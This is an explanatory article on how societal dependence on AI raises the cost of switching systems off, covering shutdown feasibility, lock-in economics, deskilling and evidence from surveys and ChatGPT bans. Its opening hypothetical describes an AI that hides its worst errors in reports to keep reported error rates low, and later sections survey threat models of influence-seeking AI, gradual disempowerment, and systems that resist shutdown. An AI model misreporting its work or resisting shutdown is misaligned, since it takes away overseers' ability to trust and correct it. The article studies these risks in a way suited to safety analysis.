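# Societal dependence on AI systems and the cost of switching them off

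## What does it mean for an AI system to be too costly to switch off?

A society depends on artificial intelligence (AI) when firms, public services and individuals have arranged so much of their work around AI systems that losing them would do serious harm. This matters for safety because switching a system off is the last protection against one that goes wrong. Even if the off switch works, the people entitled to use it may still leave the system on because they are unwilling to accept the harm that switching it off would cause.

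An AI system at an imaginary hospital group reads scans, sorts waiting lists and checks prescriptions. An auditor finds that its weekly error reports leave out some of its worst mistakes, and that the gaps are too regular to be chance. The cause may be an ordinary software fault, or the system may be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. For example, training may have rewarded it for low reported error rates, which are easiest to achieve by hiding errors. Nobody at the hospital group can tell which explanation is right. Whether the group can turn the system off depends on whether engineers can stop it, whether anyone has the authority to give the order, and whether the group and its patients can cope without it.

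### Ability, authority and affordability

A *shutdown* stops a system from running for all its users, temporarily or permanently. How difficult this is depends largely on where the system runs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutting down AI confined to data centres as relatively straightforward. It leaves open whether AI that has spread widely across personal computers can be shut down at all, and the last resorts it lists for further study include cutting off parts of the electricity grid. Copying also makes a shutdown harder, because the weights of a leading open model (the learned numbers that make up the model) take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, doubts that a state could ever prove to its rivals that it had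 deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

None of these problems arise for the hospital, because its system runs on a supplier's known machines. Authority to switch the system off is a little more complicated. The hospital's board can end the hospital's own use of it, but only the supplier, or a government with power over the supplier, can shut it down for everyone.

*Dependence* is the loss that a user or a society would suffer if a system went away, even after using every available workaround. It differs from *adoption*, which only measures use. Suppose a hospital's AI system reads 1,000 scans a day, and the hospital's remaining radiologists could read 700 without it. The hospital's dependence is the harm from the 300 scans that would go unread each day. A second hospital that also puts 1,000 scans a day through the system, but has kept enough staff to read 950, has the same adoption and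 about a sixth of the dependence. The *fallback* is the system or manual procedure that takes over a task when the AI stops, which in this case is the radiologists reading the scans themselves.

The *shutdown cost* is broader still. It is the total loss from a shutdown compared with leaving the system running harmlessly, so it also includes one-off expenses such as recalling staff and re-entering records. The comparison assumes a harmless system because any danger the hospital avoids by shutting it down is counted separately, as a benefit.

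"Too costly to switch off" can mean two different things. The loss from stopping may be greater than the expected harm of carrying on, in which case leaving the system on is the right decision. Or stopping may be the better choice, but the people in charge are unwilling to do it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from accident engineering to AI, describes this second situation, in which controllers recognise that a system should go offline but don't act. It traces their unwillingness to four kinds of dependency: organisations may need the system for revenue, essential services may rely on it, powerful investors may resist limits on their returns, and decision-makers may have staked their reputations on the project. Of these, only disrupting essential services is clearly a loss to society. A firm's lost revenue may become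 a competitor's gain, and a manager's embarrassment does not harm the public. Any of the four can keep a system running, though, and it may be hard to tell from outside which one is responsible.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the practical capacity to intervene as a function of six factors: how well people can localise the dangerous process, observe its behaviour, find someone with effective authority, and isolate the relevant components, how far important functions depend on the system, and how much independent fallback exists. The paper gives no weights or formula, so the function can serve as a checklist but not as a measure. An organisation can do well on the first four factors and still fail on the last two. The paper points out that it may keep its legal authority and physical access, yet find intervention increasingly difficult because it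 has no workable alternative to the system.

### One version, one provider, or every system of a kind

The disruption from switching off an AI system depends heavily on how much has to stop. If the fault is in the latest version of a hospital's scan-reading model, the supplier can restore the previous version, and the hospital loses whatever the update had improved. Stopping everything from that supplier is more disruptive, because the hospital must find a competitor, rebuild the links to its records and check the new system on its own patients while the supplier's other customers are all trying to do the same. If every AI system that reads scans has to stop, the hospital has no competitor to switch to and must rely on radiologists and whatever software they used before.

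Governments, too, would lose more the more AI they had to switch off. Barnett proposes banning new training runs above a set amount of computing power while letting existing models carry on, provided they are not catastrophically dangerous. If states could not trust each other's monitoring, however, their last resort would be to power down the chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it, which would also end the economic benefit of the models already in service. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it, so once a dangerous model exists, governments have to restrict ordinary use as well as training. Barnett counts societal dependence among fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the option of restraint, rates it difficult to reverse, and expects it and the political influence of AI companies to make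 each other worse.

Switching to a previous version or a competitor's model is an easy remedy only when the suspected fault is limited to the current system. If the hidden errors come from a training method that the supplier has used for years, the previous version may hide its errors too, and so may a competitor's model trained in the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a fallback must be sufficiently independent of the failure it is meant to cover. Running ten copies of a suspect system doesn't protect against its errors, and engineers would have to find and stop all ten to shut it down.

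### From Butler to Christiano

People worried about dependence on machines before computers existed. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, signing himself Cellarius, sent a New Zealand newspaper the letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which called for the destruction of every machine. He added that if anyone objected that this was impossible, it only proved that "the mischief is already done". Butler may have been half joking, and his inference goes too far, since a society can be unable to give up its machines without being ruled by them. But he saw that the difficulty of removing machines is a measure of how much a society depends on them.

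Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), cites Butler in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) but has a different reason for concern. He feared that machines would work too fast for their operators to learn in time that they should stop them. In his example, a factory owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell because he learns of the problem six months late. Such a failure to detect the problem could ruin even an owner who would have been willing to stop the machines.

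*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a passage about people becoming too dependent on machines to switch them off. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with his bombs. According to the passage, people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without handing over power or having it seized from them. Eventually nobody would be able to follow the decisions by which the machines kept society running, and "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy condemned Kaczynski as a criminal but thought the reasoning deserved an answer.

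In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, describes automated systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure while human control slowly weakens. He describes a later point when society could not recover if many of these systems failed together. By then, only a large effort to reduce dependence would help, and it "might itself be very expensive". Some systems in his account seek influence, and early on they gain it by being useful. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he said that once people have delegated the world's work to an enormous AI workforce, they have no other options, and nearly everyone doing the work, human or AI, opposes going back.

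### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that does not require any AI to seek influence. The paper uses "alignment" more broadly than most writers do, to mean the degree to which a system gives people what they want, and applies the term to economies, cultures and states as well as machines. The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
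2. People keep them in line by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed, because these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The institutions affect one another, so trouble in one spreads. Companies that grow rich on AI, for example, can spend their wealth on shaping the laws about AI.
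6. If all of them drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps for good.

In this argument, institutions come to rely less on people as people come to rely more on AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare the outcome with states that live off oil revenue, which have less need to tax their citizens and so less need to listen to them. A government that draws most of its income from taxing AI profits would be in a similar position. It would also be the body that everyone expected to order a shutdown, which would cut its own revenue.

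The paper also explains why partial limits on the role of AI tend to erode. Such limits usually give up some of the value AI could create, and the more value a rule gives up, the more a firm gains by getting round it. The paper predicts that these rules will serve mostly as stopgaps.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a chain of reasoning with historical parallels and contains no measurements of disempowerment. Its central claim, that being needed protects people more than voting does, is hard to test because, as they concede, nobody has seen a society without that protection. The argument also depends heavily on AI becoming a better substitute for human thinking across nearly every kind of work. Earlier machines replaced narrow tasks and left people to move on to others, and if AI did the same, the third step would be much weaker. Kulveit and colleagues know of no concrete plan that would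 stop the process, but they think it is still possible to intervene.

### Six ways a system becomes hard to unplug

Dependence is one obstacle to shutdown among several. After British Foreign Office officials asked him whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous, Oliver Sourbut sorted the obstacles into six properties:

- *Rapidity*: the system gains power faster than anyone can react.
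- *Imperceptibility*: nobody notices its growing power, or its harmful aims, until too late.
- *Robustness*: it has spares and backups, so that cutting one part does not stop the rest.
- *Dependence*: other valuable things rest on it, and removing it would damage them.
- *Defence*: it can resist or deter an attempt to stop it, by means that run from weapons and hacking to propaganda and legal protection.
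- *Expansionism*: it copies itself or grows, as a computer virus does.

Five of these make it harder to stop the system, or to see in time that it must be stopped. Dependence makes people unwilling to stop it, even when the warning is clear and the switch is within reach. A system can become this hard to switch off without hostile intent or technical skill. A mediocre program that schedules a city's ambulances can do so by working adequately for ten years. Robustness can also arise without hostile intent, because engineers routinely build in backups. But a determined operator can work through a list of backups and switch them off, whereas no such list exists for the habits and staffing decisions of ten thousand customers.

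Dependence makes an AI system harder to switch off in two ways. The damage a shutdown would cause makes it less desirable for everyone, and the particular people who would be harmed have a reason to fight it. That raises the question of who "we" are when someone proposes that we unplug a system. Sourbut expected dependence to be the first of the six to cause trouble in practice, and thought emotional attachment to AI companions might matter as much as money.

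### Why the problem may be manageable

There is a good case that much of this dependence will never stop people from switching off an AI system. A country that cannot live without electricity can still close one power station without trouble. Similarly, a society can depend on AI in general while depending very little on any particular system, and suspicion will often fall on a particular one. Rival models do similar work, and older versions are often still available. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, its customers could turn to its remaining models or to other companies. Dependence is measured by the loss that remains after workarounds, so each good substitute reduces it. People also give up valuable things when they have a good reason. Airlines ground aircraft and hospitals withdraw drugs, at real expense, once a regulator shows them a fault.

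Sienicki and Sienicki have doubts about off switches but accept that disconnecting a model is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. They name independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions as ways to make disconnection less disruptive.

Whether that is enough depends on the system. An older model helps only if it does not share the fault, and a manual procedure helps only if people still know how to carry it out. A good reason to switch the system off may also be slow to emerge. Christiano suspects that societies will not respond without a clear warning, and that if they are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized failure to warn them. The hospital with radiologists for 950 scans can act on an auditor's hunch and apologise later if it was wrong, but with radiologists for only 700 it will want proof first, and will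 keep using the system while it looks for that proof.

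## Why does a technology become harder to leave the longer it is used?

A hospital that keeps using a suspect AI system while it looks for proof may find the system harder to leave next year than it is now. Economists call this kind of process *path dependence*, in which early choices, sometimes made for trivial reasons, make later choices easier or harder. The two main causes are that newcomers tend to join whatever technology is already popular, and that existing users build up investments they would lose by switching.

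### How an early lead can settle a market

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) modelled two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks the technology that is worth more to them at that moment. A technology's worth to a person is *a* + *rn*, where *a* is what it would be worth to them if nobody else used it, *n* is the number of people who already use it, and *r* is the value that each of those users adds. Extra users can make a technology better because its makers learn from experience, or because people benefit from having compatible equipment. Half of the people naturally prefer A, and half prefer B.

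Suppose that people who prefer A get a benefit of 20 from A and 9 from B, that people who prefer B get the reverse, and that each existing user of a technology adds 2 to its benefit. Someone who prefers B gives up 11 by choosing A. Once A has six more users than B, the extra users add 12, so even this person chooses A, as does everyone who comes later. The same happens with B if it gets six ahead. Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one. If new users are equally likely to prefer A or B, the market settles after 36 arrivals on average. If the first three people happen to prefer A, its chance of taking the whole market rises from one half to three quarters, although neither technology has changed.

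The winner need not be the better technology. B might have been worth more to everyone if it had attracted the same number of users, but nobody who arrives late has a reason to choose it. Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the model and shows that small subsidies to the losing technology achieve nothing once the market has tipped, because each new user widens the gap. The paper also shows that both technologies can survive if the benefits of popularity level off, and that they will share the market if a technology gets more expensive as it spreads, as hydroelectric power does because the best dam sites are used first.

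Several companies still compete to offer the most capable AI models, so no provider has won that market yet. Arthur's model may better fit the contest between AI and older ways of working, since schools, software makers and employers all adjust to whichever method most people use. However, adopters in his model choose once and keep what they chose, so it explains why newcomers choose what most others use, but not what happens to existing users who want to leave.

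### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) recounts how the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop its typebars from jamming, and how the arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs soon avoided the jamming problem. But the people who developed touch typing late in that decade used Remington's keyboard. Typists then learned QWERTY because employers had QWERTY machines, and employers bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but trained typists could not easily learn a new layout, so the manufacturers adopted QWERTY.

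David believed that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reviewed the typing tests and the industry's early history and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse. A 1956 US government test had also failed to confirm the Navy's result, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

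Their later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, extends the criticism to Arthur. Someone who knows that B is better can buy the rights to it, subsidise the first users and recover the money from later ones. A market will therefore stay with a technology known to be inferior only if nobody can profit from correcting the mistake, which Liebowitz and Margolis think is rare. They point to home video recorders. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but the rival VHS format overtook it within months of its American launch in 1977, largely because VHS tapes ran for longer.

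David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that this reasoning is circular, since it rules out market failure by assuming that markets would have corrected it. He also objected that the sceptics demanded proof from the other side when they had never shown that actual outcomes are close to the best possible. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, takes a middle position. He argues that, whether or not Dvorak's layout is better, there was always a chance that somebody would invent a better keyboard, and it is hard to see what could have persuaded the first typists to wait for it.

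The sceptics seem to have the stronger case on the facts about keyboards. That matters less for AI than it might seem, because the dispute is about whether people stay with a technology when they could have known better. A hospital that adopts an AI system in good faith and discovers hidden errors four years later has not made that mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people often end up with outcomes like this, which they regret in hindsight and find expensive to change. They deny only that these outcomes are inefficient, given what people knew at the time.

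### When the cost of leaving overtakes the benefit

In Klemperer's account, a buyer faces a *switching cost* when changing sellers would mean repeating an investment specific to the current one, such as learning a software package. Sellers attract new customers with low prices, then raise them once those customers cannot easily leave, a pattern he calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. Some sellers also make leaving harder on purpose. Gillette, for example, repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other companies' blades would not fit. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Klemperer and Joseph Farrell, adds that locked-in customers are slow to change supplier even when they could have predicted that a rival would become more efficient.

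A customer who would lose 50 by leaving will put up with any price rise of less than 50, and also with a safety risk if the harm they expect from it is worth less than 50.

Suppose a safer alternative to a firm's AI system is worth 10 a year for five years, or 50 in all, whenever the firm switches. Each year of use adds 12 to the cost of leaving, because the firm connects more of its work to the system. After one year leaving costs 12, so the firm gains 38 by switching. After four years leaving costs 48, and the gain is only 2. After five years it costs 60, so the firm is better off staying, even though the alternative is as good as it was at the start. If the first warning of a danger comes after three years and an investigation takes two more to confirm it, switching will no longer pay by the time the firm has proof. It would then pay only if the danger were serious enough to make the alternative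 worth more than 12 a year.

This result depends on the cost continuing to rise at the same rate. If the yearly increase halved each year, from 12 to 6 to 3 and so on, the total cost would stay below 24 and leaving would always be worthwhile.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. While a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Part of the reason is political, because groups with an interest in keeping the technology form around it and obstruct attempts to restrict it (*Social Control of Technological Risks*, *UCLA Law Review*). The dilemma is particularly awkward with a misaligned AI system,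 since some of its faults may show up only after people have relied on it for important work.

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be eased. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list from his work include keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that tolerate error. Decisions are also easier to reverse in a system of many small units than in one with a few very large ones. Measures like these would reduce the 12 in the numerical example.

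### What ties users to AI

The cost of leaving an AI system has several layers, and they differ in what they tie the user to.

| Layer | What leaving requires | Ties the user mainly to |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and interfaces | Rewriting and retesting instructions, learning new screens | One provider |
| Connected data | Converting records and rebuilding links | One provider |
| Agents embedded in workflows | Redesigning chains of tasks, permissions and checks | One provider, and AI in general where no person can take over the chain |
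| Staff no longer employed | Recruiting people, if they can be found | AI in general |
| Skills no longer practised | Retraining, with lower quality in the meantime | AI in general |
| Facilities built on expected demand | Finding another use for them or accepting the loss | AI in general |

A hospital that has only written prompts for a scan-reading model can probably move them to a competitor's model within weeks. It should test them again, because two models may respond differently to the same instruction. Moving data takes longer if the supplier stores it in its own format. Agents (AI systems that carry out sequences of tasks by themselves) are even harder to replace. An agent may read a scan, book the follow-up appointment, order the blood test and write to the patient's doctor. To replace it, the hospital has to work out what the agent did at each step, including any adjustments that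 nobody wrote down.

None of this makes the supplier's competitors any safer, but these costs are highest when a single provider has to stop. If the hospital has let its radiologists go, however, it may be able to change suppliers every year and still be unable to manage without AI for a week. Laying off staff also saves money immediately, while the harm appears only when the system stops, so a manager looking at this year's budget has little reason to hold back.

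Data centres tie investors and electricity companies to AI more than they tie its users. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey estimate that demand for data-centre capacity could grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts by 2030, with AI accounting for around 70 per cent of the total. A data centre can usually run another company's models, so its owners may lose little when one provider stops. They would lose a great deal if overall demand for AI collapsed, as the owners of coal-fired power stations do when a country gives up coal.

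### Can people relearn what they have stopped doing?

Skill is the layer with the most evidence. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) draws on several studies of people who handed part of their work to a machine. In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than a control group on exams taken without it. In another 2025 study, by Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors used AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. After 12 weeks, their detection rate without the AI was 21 per cent lower than before.

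The colonoscopy study is more relevant to shutdown because the doctors already had the skill, while Bastani's students may never have learned it. A failure to learn would still leave a profession short of competent recruits. However, the colonoscopy study compared doctors before and after a change, so it cannot rule out other causes. Older research on airline pilots suggests that the loss depends on the kind of skill. Pilots who relied on autopilots kept their manual dexterity fairly well but lost more of their ability to keep track of the flight.

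Park and colleagues combine such findings into a mathematical model with two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

*H* is human skill and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, both from 0 to 1. The first equation gives the change in skill over time. People learn at a rate set by α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster when they have some skill to build on (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). They forget at a rate set by β, in proportion to how much they delegate. The small number ε lets complete beginners make some progress.

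The second equation gives the change in delegation. People delegate more when the AI's ability, *K*, exceeds their own, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also copy one another. D̄ is the average level of delegation, and δ is the strength of social pressure.

Park and colleagues then simulate 100 people over 200 steps at different levels of AI ability, *K*. When *K* is below 0.80, average skill stays above 0.80. Skill ends at 0.59 when *K* is 0.85, at 0.16 when *K* is 0.90 and near zero when *K* is 0.95. They place the critical threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls fastest. They call the result an *enrichment paradox*, after a finding in ecology that a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. They estimate *K* for real models by dividing AI scores on four professional tests by expert scores, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1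 in April 2025. They treat these figures as upper limits, since tests may overstate how well a model does real work.

There are good reasons not to rely on the threshold. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate more whenever the AI is better than they are, so a threshold a little above 0.8 is not surprising. In the paper's solution without random variation, people who start at 0.95 and delegate very little remain highly skilled at every level of AI ability below 1. The model closely matches mathematics scores from 15 countries, but that test uses internet access as a stand-in for delegation and does not involve *K*. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and say that current evidence supports the rates of forgetting but does not yet support a sudden collapse.

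The claim that lost skill is nearly impossible to recover also depends heavily on the assumptions. If ε is zero, someone with no skill can never learn anything, because the equation multiplies the rate of learning by existing skill. The main version sets ε at 0.01. The paper's supplement gives an estimate of about 2,000 units of time for people to get from no skill to half of full skill after a shutdown brings delegation to zero. That estimate appears to leave out the model's assumption that people learn faster as they improve. Solving the equation with the same settings gives about 92 units, and the paper's sensitivity test gives 78. The simulations do not fix the length of a unit. Ninety-two weeks is less than two years, and 92 months is nearly eight. For recovery to take centuries, as the paper warns it might after a decade of delegation, each unit would have to last more than two years.

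Even eight years is far too long for a hospital with patients waiting, so the model's warning still matters in practice. But recovery time depends heavily on ε, which represents whatever helps beginners to learn, such as teachers, manuals, apprenticeships and perhaps retired staff. With ε at 0.25, recovery takes only 28 units. A profession that stops practising but keeps its teachers would therefore recover much faster than one that also loses its teachers. The model also suggests that regular practice without AI would slow the loss of skills. Researchers have not yet followed people for long enough after removing an AI system to find out how quickly real skills return.

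### AI can also make leaving cheaper

Much of the work of changing suppliers is rewriting programs and converting records, and AI coding agents can do a good deal of both. The hospital could ask an agent to rebuild the links between its patient records and a new scan-reading system, then have engineers test them on old scans. If such tools halved the yearly increase in the cost of leaving in the earlier example, from 12 to 6, leaving would cost 48 in year eight and still be worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile in year nine, when the cost reached 54. The firm would have twice as long to act on a warning. Suppliers can resist by restricting access to data or by changing formats, as Gillette did with its blades, but coding agents make it cheaper for customers to respond.

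These savings apply mostly to the layers that tie users to one provider. David noticed a similar imbalance in the typewriter industry, where converting machines became cheaper while retraining the growing number of typists became more expensive. An AI agent can translate a hospital's software in a few days, but it cannot replace several years of practice that a radiologist has missed. It may help with retraining. When Bastani and colleagues gave students a version of GPT-4 that offered hints instead of answers, the fall in exam scores disappeared.

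Cheap conversion helps most when the hospital is moving from one AI system to another. A shutdown of every AI system would also stop the agents that do the converting, so the hospital would have to finish the conversion beforehand.

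## How dependent on AI is society now, and what would a shutdown cost?

How much a hospital should spend on preparing to stop using its AI system, which it may never need to do, depends on what a shutdown would cost. The usual statistics on AI count users, so they don't measure that cost. AI is now common at work, but there is much less evidence on how dependent people are on it. That evidence suggests that a small share of people and a few industries, especially software, would lose a great deal if AI stopped, while most workplaces could probably still return to their old methods.

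### Why counting users is not enough

A quarter of American business establishments use AI, and the share is above 60 per cent in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau survey data reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In August 2026, 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Yet in a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

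These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. The Census figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a factory with 5,000 workers, whereas more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. But even a perfect count of users would not measure dependence. An office worker who asks a chatbot to polish an email every morning is a daily user, but would lose only a few minutes a day without it. A bank that uses AI to check every payment overnight may have few employees who consider themselves AI users, but it might be unable to open the next day if the AI were switched off.

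Profits are not a much better guide to dependence. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37 per cent of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although 80 per cent said it had made them personally more productive. The other 63 per cent may still depend on it. Suppose every insurer in a country uses AI to handle claims, lays off half its claims staff and cuts its prices by the amount it saves. The insurers' profits stay the same, but they can no longer handle their claims if the AI stops. A company can also earn large profits from AI that the public would hardly miss, such as a program that writes advertisements.

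Time saved is a closer measure of dependence, since a worker who loses AI must find those hours again or leave the work undone. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026. Of these, 55 per cent did not use AI regularly. Only 9 per cent said it saved them eight hours a week or more, but they accounted for over half of all the time saved. The hours are workers' own estimates, and the respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample. Still, the savings are so uneven that the average user is a very poor guide to how much workers depend on AI.

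Employers may already have filled the time AI saves with more work. At workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66 per cent of workers said their employer had come to expect more of them, compared with 25 per cent where only a few people used it. Once an employer has raised its targets, staff who lose access to AI will fail to meet them.

Gallup found in May 2026 that only 14 per cent of employees in organisations that use AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). People who still follow their old procedures, and use AI only to do parts of them faster, could go back to working without it fairly easily. These findings are probably the best sign that dependence is still shallow in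 most workplaces, although employees may not notice AI that runs in the background.

### Paying people to give AI up

Economists can estimate the value of something people get for little or no money by asking how much they would accept to go without it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, did this with 1,908 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one amount picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. They then used the answers to estimate how many users would refuse at any given price.

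Half of the users would have accepted about $11 to give up AI for a month. The average was $124.50 because some users valued it much more highly, and 12 per cent refused even $500. Multiplying the average by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The average valuation had fallen slightly since March, but there were more users.

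An advantage of this method is that people take their workarounds into account, so someone who would happily go back to a search engine asks for less money. The question covers all AI tools at once, so nobody can plan to switch from ChatGPT to a competitor. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, or between people who used one tool and people who used several. They suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. If so, stopping a single provider would cost consumers much less than $172 billion.

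The estimate is weakest for the people who depend on AI most, because it counts everyone who refused $500 as wanting exactly $500. If those 12 per cent would have wanted $2,000 on average, the overall average would be about $300 instead of $124.50. The offers were also hypothetical, and a year without AI might be worse than twelve separate months.

The $172 billion figure has a bigger problem as an estimate of what a shutdown would cost. Each person imagined losing AI while their bank, doctor and employer kept it, so the figure leaves out what firms and public services would lose. Some of that loss would also fall on the same consumers, through missed appointments and late payments.

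### Taking AI away from volunteers

Researchers can also take AI away for a while and observe the effects. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at the university KAIST asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go four working days without large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The researchers had participants open an online diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and interviewed them afterwards.

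Participants underestimated how long their work would take, and some grew anxious or worked overtime. They found ordinary web searches laborious. Several put tasks off or dropped them, and others accepted lower quality. One graduate student stopped perfecting her English emails to her professor. The junior developer in the group called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Another participant said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

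The four days also brought some benefits. Participants understood their work better when they had to reason it through, and felt that the results were their own. They had avoided asking colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden, but some who did ask found people more helpful than AI.

This is a very small study, and six of the ten participants were students. Oh and colleagues chose people who scored high on a dependence questionnaire, so their reactions do not represent those of ordinary users. The study had no comparison group and did not measure how much work anyone finished. The instructions required each person to write at least five diary entries a day for four days, which accounts for all 200 entries, so the total is little indication of how often they missed AI. The study does describe the forms a loss can take. People may catch up on four days of postponed work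 the following week, but they may never catch up on a month of it.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid 57 experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects (software whose code anyone may inspect and reuse) and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. An earlier trial, in the first half of 2025, had found that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Ten programmers took part in both trials, and in the new one their tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI. For the other programmers, the estimated reduction was 4 per cent. Both of the new estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

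METR considers the new figures unreliable because the trial lost the people and tasks that would probably have shown the largest effects. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants did not submit some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may explain some of the refusals. Even so, a programmer who turns down $50 an hour to work on his own project because he would have to do half of it without AI shows a kind of dependence that the trial's timings do not measure.

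### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A ban affects even the keenest users because people can't choose whether it applies to them. At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned about four weeks later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four working days after it. To separate the effect of the ban from other events, they subtracted the change over the same days among programmers in Austria, France and Spain.

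Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, though they closed fewer routine issues. Less experienced programmers became more active. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two working days, but the increase then shrank. They may have become more active because they had been losing more time to ChatGPT's faulty code than they saved by using it.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban in *Beyond Code* and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for about four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. Access raised beginners' productivity the most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

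The studies' different lengths may explain much of their disagreement. Software projects go through cycles of design, writing, testing and review, so four days may be too short for a loss to appear. The measures of output also differed. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a person did any work of a given kind each day, which would miss a programmer who still contributed daily but did less. The longer study seems the better guide to a shutdown lasting weeks.

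Neither is much of a guide to the effects of a shutdown today. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Italy blocked it. Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available, and anyone could get round the block with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. At the time, Copilot could do little more than complete blocks of code. By early 2026, according to METR, a single coding agent, Claude Code, was writing about 4 per cent of the changes programmers recorded on GitHub. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 31 per cent of respondents at large organisations said they were rolling out coding agents at scale.

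The same survey found that 32 per cent of organisations had decided against buying a piece of software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Programs that agents wrote keep running when the agents stop, but the company may have nobody who can repair them. That problem might take months to appear, and the Italian ban could not have revealed it.

### Finding the tasks that have no substitute

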